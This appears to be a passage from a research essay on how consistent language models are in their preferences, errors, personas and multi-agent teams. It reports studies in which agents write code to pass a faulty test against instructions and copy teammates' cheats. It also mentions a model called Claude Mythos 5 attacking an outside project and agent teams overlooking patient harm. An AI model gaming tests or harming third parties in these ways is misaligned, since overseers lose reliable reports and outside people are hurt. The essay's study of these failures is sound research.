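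Comparing two separate outputs can reveal a contradiction that neither shows alone. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ask models separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself.

Sampling can also produce confident but opposite replies from a pass that favors neither answer. Suppose someone asks whether to sell their house, and the model gives "Yes" and "No" a probability of 50% each. Whichever word the software draws, later passes take it as input and will probably produce reasons to support it. Either reply may be well argued, and better models write more coherent replies in this sense, but that doesn't show whether they would give the same reply if asked again.

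### Personas

The idea that a language model's characters are separate from the model owes much to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues. The paper distinguishes the simulator, which is the model together with the sampling software, from the simulacra, which are the characters it produces. Because the training text covers all kinds of human behavior, the same model can produce both kind and abusive characters. Similarly, a theater can stage one play about a pacifist and another about a warlord, and each character can be consistent even though the theater has no position on war.

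Researchers can therefore get different results from the same answers, depending on which unit they choose. Suppose one prompt makes a model answer as a doctor who always recommends a vaccine, and another makes it answer as a quack who always advises against it. Researchers ask each character the same yes-or-no question 30 times, and the doctor is right every time. The quack makes the same error every time, so its error-incoherence is 0. If the researchers instead treat all 60 answers as attempts by one model, the error rate is 50% and the error-incoherence is 0.5 in the Brier version.

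Personas can do harm even though they are only roles. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* points out that the difference between playing an agent and being one matters less once the system can affect the world, for example by sending email. A character that steadily pursues a bad aim for one afternoon could do a lot of damage.

More recent research tests whether personas correspond to anything stable inside the network. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their internal activity as each role answered 240 questions. In all three models, the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant. When the researchers used this difference to keep internal activity close to the assistant's usual range, two of the models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful responses to prompts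 that asked them to play harmful characters, and did no worse on tests of ability.

However, the default persona was only loosely fixed. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to it while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users described emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. A model's distance from the assistant persona depended mostly on the user's latest message, not on the model's earlier position. This looks more like a role that is set again with each message than a character with its own aims. But these were conversations rather than long tasks, and Mythos 5 showed considerable momentum when it attacked an outside project.

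A character's distance from the assistant is also a poor guide to what the character wants. Lu and colleagues found that the "angel" and "demon" characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful responses.

Other evidence suggests that models learn the traits that make up a persona early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied four traits and found that the internal patterns for them form early in the first stage of training. Later training changes how strongly a model expresses a trait but doesn't erase the pattern. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training models on stories about people also gives assistants traits from the human characters they resemble.

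Both results fit what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model. In this account, a model first learns from text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. This could explain why the version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text did so much worse on the preference ladders than the assistant version. Without the later training, the model may have answered as many different characters instead of only as the assistant.

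*Where is the Mind?* (2026) uses "persona" only for a stable, recognizable profile with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, and notes that many of the characters a model can play may not qualify. Personas in this sense are coherent by definition, so researchers still need to measure how many of a model's characters are personas and how long the model stays in one. Nobody seems to have measured how either changes with capability. The three models that Lu and colleagues compared came from different developers, so differences in size can't be separated from differences in training.

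### One model, and others that make the same mistakes

Hägele and colleagues calculate error-incoherence from repeated attempts by one fixed model, so the unit is the model. In practice, the measure mostly describes the model in its usual persona, since exam questions and programming tasks rarely bring out another. It doesn't measure whether other models make the same mistakes, which matters to anyone who wants to check one model's answer with a second.

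Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the study controlled for whether they had the same developer or design.

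Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group that came from other developers. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups.

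Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this trend, because when a key is wrong, strong models that all give the true answer are all marked wrong. Even if the trend is entirely real, it is weak evidence of a shared goal, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text, which is a simpler explanation for shared mistakes.

Two models that make the same mistake may not consistently believe it. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge true and false claims, and corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. When both models in a pair accepted a false claim, they had also both accepted the opposite claim in 30% to 78% of cases.

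Choosing models from different families helped less than one might expect. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the chance that both accept the same false claim is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that chance only to 8.2%, whereas halving both error rates would reduce it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues used one type of probe to read models' judgments from their internal activity, and found a correlation of 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the mixed pairs still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of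 probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

### Does a team average out its members' errors?

Averaging many attempts by o4-mini removed most of its variance because the attempts were independent. The members of a team may not be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took a majority vote. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, they are worth about

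*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges with the same individual abilities would have reached about 94%. Voting removed little of the error because the models often made the same mistakes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Not all of these were clear mistakes, because the standard was the majority opinion of 100 people and some of the sentences are ambiguous.

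These judges worked separately, and each answered the whole question. But agents in a team usually divide the work or build on what others have done, which can create errors that no member would have made alone.

### Problems that nobody owns

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals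 and had to decide which mattered more.

Each team had a manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, which couldn't message each other. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and only one to five points with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

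The apparent pattern of teams getting worse as models improve did not hold in a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety, but the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the gap has no clear trend with capability.

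They attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. To test this, they had a Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The Claude model had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its notes, though it had to support them with quotations. On the recommender task, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

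If this explanation is right, the individual agents were fairly coherent but the team was not. Each agent stuck to its assignment, which is often what a user wants, but none was assigned the safety of the whole program. The teams' results were more scattered, and their average also moved toward lower cost and more missed cases, so dividing the work produced a systematic error.

Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. The written requirements alone hardly affected how often agents tested the program. They seem to have worked by making each agent more cautious. All five models were Claude models, so it isn't clear how far the results apply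 to others.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents that see each other's work can also copy each other's errors. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, filing the plans and predictions in advance. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. Agents could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed this test or reporting the problem, or they could cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

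The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments. They come from several experiments with slightly different instructions.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34% |
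| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unlabeled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

This is the clearest example of a team turning variance into a shared error. If the cheating rates were the same on every problem, an agent that cheats 7% of the time would have an error-incoherence of 0.93 in the unit-test version of the measure, because it cheats only occasionally. After agents see an accepted cheat, the rate rises to 94% and the error-incoherence would fall to 0.06, so they behave far more consistently and far worse even though the model hasn't changed.

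Agents cheated partly because they saw a teammate cheat and partly because the team instructions told them that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. That sentence by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. In a later experiment that included the sentence, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%. The effect of seeing a cheat is therefore still large, but smaller than the jump from 4% to 94% suggests.

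Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may take the label as permission, or the copied code may show them how to pass a test that every correct program fails. Both probably contribute, since agents copied accepted cheats most often but also copied many rejected ones.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the unlabeled work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem. In a separate experiment, though, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record. Cheating seems to have spread mostly as a pattern in the shared text rather than as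 a lasting goal.

The effect also depended on the model. When the models could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 58% instead of 17%, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So errors don't always spread through a team, and training may be able to prevent them from spreading.

### One agent for each person

The members of those teams all had the same task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that serve different people who share a resource, and compared them with a single coordinator serving everyone. Each agent can be perfectly coherent in pursuing its own user's aims while the group wastes the resource. Similarly, each member of the company board can have consistent preferences even though the board votes in a circle.

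In one of four simulated settings, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent run jobs on a shared computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Sonnet 5. The coordinators achieved 64% with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

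Agents sometimes did better when they communicated less. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, Opus 5 agents that couldn't message each other succeeded with 81% of urgent patients, compared with 69.5% for agents that could. Both groups could read shared patient notes.

A third setting gives some idea of how random such failures are. Agents placed group orders and bookings, and the researchers checked whether the result honored one user's particular request. When they reran failed episodes unchanged, 45.5% succeeded for Opus 5 teams and 30.3% for Sonnet 5 teams. Much of the failure therefore varied from run to run, but it also had a repeatable cause. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often acted before the message reached it. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of the failed Opus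 5 episodes succeeded on a rerun.

With the right instructions, teams could beat the coordinator. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, while the coordinator, without these instructions, reached 84.3%. Separate agents can therefore work well together, but this comparison doesn't show whether they would beat a coordinator with equally good instructions.

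### When a team needs its members to differ

Sometimes a group does better if its members don't all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent in a group of nine requested one of two resources. To complete all eight jobs, the group needed at least six requests for the first resource and two for the second. If all nine agents reason identically and choose the first, each has made a sensible choice, but the group can't complete all the jobs.

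In one condition, the researchers put a different random number in each agent's prompt. The total number of requests for the first resource hardly changed, at 158 out of 216 compared with 160, but the requests were now mixed within groups, and nine of the 24 groups completed every job. A researcher who measured only the variation in the agents' choices would have counted the mixing as a loss of consistency, although it allowed those groups to succeed.

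## How preferences can grow more consistent while errors grow less so

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models tend to have fewer cycles in their preferences. But Hägele and colleagues found that larger models' errors on hard questions are sometimes less consistent than smaller models', and that errors become less consistent when a model reasons or acts for longer.

Both results can be right, for any of four reasons. The same improvement may move the two scores in opposite directions. Preference studies may average away variation that the error study counts. The tasks also differ in length, since a choice between two options takes one step and an agent's task can take hundreds. Finally, models may really fail to act on their preferences.

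### One improvement, two scores

In a simple example that comes from none of the studies, an agent ranks A above B and B above C. Offered any two of them, it picks the higher-ranked one with probability *q*, independently of its other choices. Its three choices can form a cycle in two ways. With one slip, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, which has probability *q*²(1 − *q*). With two slips, it goes around the other way, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*)². The total is

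*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *q*)² = *q*(1 − *q*).

Now suppose the agent's ranking is also correct, so every slip is an error. The error rate on each pair is then 1 − *q*, so the error-incoherence in the Brier version is *q*.

| Chance of picking the better option (*q*) | Chance of a cycle | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 9% | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 4.75% | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.99 |

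When *q* rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the agent makes half as many slips. Its preferences would then score as more coherent in a preference study, and its errors as less coherent in an error study.

The example assumes the same *q* for every pair. Choosing between A and C should be easier than choosing between A and B, but this doesn't matter much. Suppose the appeal of each option fluctuates by the same amount, following a bell curve. An agent that picks correctly between neighbors 90% of the time will then pick A over C 99.5% of the time. Improving its accuracy between neighbors from 90% to 95% cuts cycles from 1.4% to 0.3% and still raises error-incoherence from 0.90 to 0.95.

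Whether the agent's ranking is correct matters more. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, but the agent ranks B above A. The chance of a cycle is the same as before. But as *q* rises from 0.90 to 0.95, error-incoherence falls from 0.25 to 0.14, because the agent makes its one settled mistake more consistently. Steadier choices therefore raise error-incoherence if the remaining errors are slips, and can lower it if they are settled mistakes.

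In Graham and colleagues' comparison on the hardest MMLU questions, the largest models changed their answers less often than the smallest but had higher error-incoherence in two of three model families, as expected from the table. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell with size, as it does for the agent with the wrong ranking. If choosing between a kayak and a horse is more like answering an easy question than a hard one, the findings of the preference and error studies on size barely conflict.

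The choices also have to be independent. If a model used one ranking throughout half of its conversations and the reverse ranking in the other half, *q* would be 50% overall, but no single conversation would contain a cycle.

Finally, the example assumes that the agent has a single ranking and departs from it only by chance. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven open models. Each model repeatedly compared every pair of 50 items in four sets: the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. If one ranking with equal noise explained the choices, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C would pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule too often for random sampling to explain, even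 when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

Some of these violations might still fit the looser formula that Mazeika and colleagues used, which lets some options fluctuate more than others. But GPT-OSS 20B's choices formed a cycle that no amount of noise around a single ranking could produce. It usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

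Researchers could use repeated choices like these to find out how much of the fall in cycles comes only from models making the same choice more often when asked again. They would count the cycles among each model's most common choices for every pair. If larger models have fewer cycles only in their individual choices, they have become steadier. If they also have fewer in their most common choices, their rankings have become more consistent. Populations and half-lives have right answers, so researchers could also use the same data to measure error-incoherence. Seven models of different designs and generations are too few to establish a trend, but they would show whether the two scores move in opposite directions on the same answers.

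### What averaging hides

Mazeika and colleagues pool a model's answers to each question before they fit a utility function. When they check how well the function predicts other choices, they count only the option the model picked more often in each pair. Suppose a model picks a horse over a kayak in six attempts out of ten. A utility function that ranks the horse higher then predicts this pair perfectly. If the horse were the right answer to an exam question, the same ten attempts would give an error rate of 40% and an error-incoherence of 0.6.

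Averaging a model's choices can even produce a ranking that the model never used. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse, such as a betrayal or an act of unfairness. Each model went through twelve sets of choices, covering six levels of severity with the options in both orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices leaned toward a single ranking, but it gave the higher-ranked violation a probability of at least 90% in every pair in only 8 sets. When the researchers averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. None of them matched the ranking in any individual set.

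This variation came from the scenarios and the order of the options. It wasn't sampling noise, because Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the models. In one set, reversing the order changed Grok's ranking of one type of violation from worst to second least bad. It can be reasonable to rank violations differently when their severity changes, but not when only the order of the two options does.

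Averaging can also create cycles, as it does for the company board whose members each have consistent preferences. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several rankings often predicted a model's choices better than a single ranking. Gemma 4 31B, for example, seemed to have one ranking in the moral dilemmas and about three for jokes, so a user who asked it once to choose between jokes would get an answer based on only one of those rankings.

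Pooling helps explain how one model can look coherent in a preference study and erratic in an error study, but it is less useful for explaining why preferences become more coherent as models improve. Wang and colleagues counted cycles in individual choices, apparently with only one choice per pair, and more capable models still had fewer cycles on the Quora-style questions. If pooling were the whole explanation, that trend should have disappeared.

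Averaging up to 32 answers sharply lowered o4-mini's error-incoherence, but Hägele and colleagues tried this with only one model. The remaining check is to repeat it across a model family, which would show whether larger models' averaged answers become more consistent, as their averaged preferences do.

### One step or hundreds

A model can state a preference with a single letter, while a programming agent may take 200 actions, any of which can go wrong. As in the earlier example, an agent that slips often enough fails nearly every time, so accumulated slips don't by themselves make errors less consistent.

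If an agent makes a consistent mistake as well as random ones, its error-incoherence rises on longer jobs as the random mistakes become more frequent. Suppose ten unit tests check a program, and the agent always fails one because it has misread the assignment. If it fails each of the other nine 1% of the time on a short job and 10% of the time on a long one, its error-incoherence rises from 0.08 to 0.43. The agent misreads the assignment just as consistently on the long job, but the misreading causes a smaller share of its errors.

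Extra steps don't always make choices less consistent. Reasoning usually improved consistency in the ladder study by Ajayi and colleagues, and so did bigger reasoning budgets in the error study. But when the error study compared attempts that happened to be short or long, the longer ones were less consistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more answers than a short one can. If so, longer attempts would give more varied answers because of the question, whatever the model.

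Preference studies could look for the same pattern by sorting a model's choices by how long it reasoned about them. If longer reasoning also goes with more preference cycles, the preference and error results differ partly because the preference results come from quicker responses than the error results do. If it doesn't, reasoning length affects choosing what one likes differently from finding the right answer. Neither result would show what happens over hundreds of actions. To learn that, researchers would have to assign task length at random.

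### Preferring one thing and doing another

People can know what they want and still not do it. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* describes someone who keeps making and abandoning the same kind of commitment without ever changing their approach. A model could similarly rank its options perfectly but not pursue any of them for long.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. For each of seven models, they fitted a ranking of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and the rankings predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the model's entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing what was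 at stake.

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high vs. one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Prompt urging strong effort vs. ordinary prompt | 76.8% |
| Harmful cause vs. no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The other two show that the models could write better or worse and that they responded somewhat to the cause. So the rankings predict more choices of the same kind, but they didn't act as incentives.

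This isn't necessarily incoherent. A good translator may prefer one charity to another and still do her best work for both. Developers presumably want the same from a model, and it would be more worrying if the quality of a translation depended on whose lives the sponsor would save. A model would be more clearly incoherent if it was free to choose between two projects, said it preferred one, and then worked on the other.

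A model's decisions can also fail to match its description of its own preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, whether they would diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They then worked out which penalties for missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals best explained the decisions. If a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm and deferring isn't an option, a doctor should diagnose the illness whenever its probability exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A model that states this ratio but waits until the probability reaches 25% is acting as if a missed illness were only three times as bad.

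The models' decisions fitted such costs fairly well. But all the models struggled to describe the costs that explained their decisions, or to adopt different ones when asked. Their decisions were more orderly than their descriptions of them, so a researcher who relied on the descriptions would have mispredicted the decisions.

Claude Mythos 5's attack on an outside software project was a more serious conflict, because the model often said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. There is good evidence that models' conduct can differ from their stated preferences, but much less evidence that this gap widens as models improve. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, larger models named their top-ranked option more often than smaller ones did, which suggests that the gap narrows, at least when acting takes only one step. To support this explanation, researchers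 would need to find a gap on tasks that the model has been shown to be able to do.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test several sizes of one model family on ten small projects, such as building a website for an animal shelter or cataloguing old maps. They would first ask each model which project it prefers in each of the 45 possible pairs, 30 times per pair, with the options in both orders. In separate runs, they would give the same model a workspace with materials for two of the projects and time to finish only one. Each project would have a version that takes about five actions and one that takes about 200, and the model would get one at random. With 30 runs per pair at each length, the workspace runs would total 2,700 per model.

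The researchers would record which project, if any, the finished work advanced. They would then measure preference cycles and error-incoherence for the stated choices and for both lengths of task. To define errors, they could infer the model's own ranking from half of its stated choices and count departures from that ranking in the other half and in the tasks. Since the model's ranking might be poor, some pairs should also have an objectively better option, such as a project the client has said is worth more.

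In a further set of runs, researchers would assign the project instead of letting the model choose. Without these runs, a model that lacks the skill to finish its favorite project would look like one that doesn't act on its preferences.

| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The scores respond differently to one improvement | Stronger models choose more steadily, so cycles fall and error-incoherence rises, even among stated choices |
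| Averaging hides variation | The trends agree once both scores use single choices or both use averages |
| Long tasks add inconsistency | Five-action runs match the stated choices, but 200-action runs stray, even when researchers assign the project |
| Models don't act on their preferences | Agents reliably finish assigned projects but, given a choice, often work on the one they ranked lower |

More than one of these patterns could appear, and the size of each would then matter more than its presence.

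In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 personas with different priorities, such as caring about the environment or about their own payoff. They measured each persona's preferences with 15 standard tests from behavioral economics, then had it play three games in which individual and group interests conflict. Their statistical model estimates what an agent values separately from how it acts on those values, allowing for random lapses, a habit of repeating the last move, and a tendency to look only one round ahead.

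Preferences measured by the standard tests did not consistently predict how the agents played the games. But a model fitted to one game helped predict play in the others, so the agents' behavior had some consistency that the tests missed. The games involve other players, so an agent might depart from its stated preferences because of what it expects the others to do. Wang and colleagues avoided that problem by having each AI model work alone on the task it chose, but they stopped the workplace tasks too early to see whether the model would have stayed with its choice.
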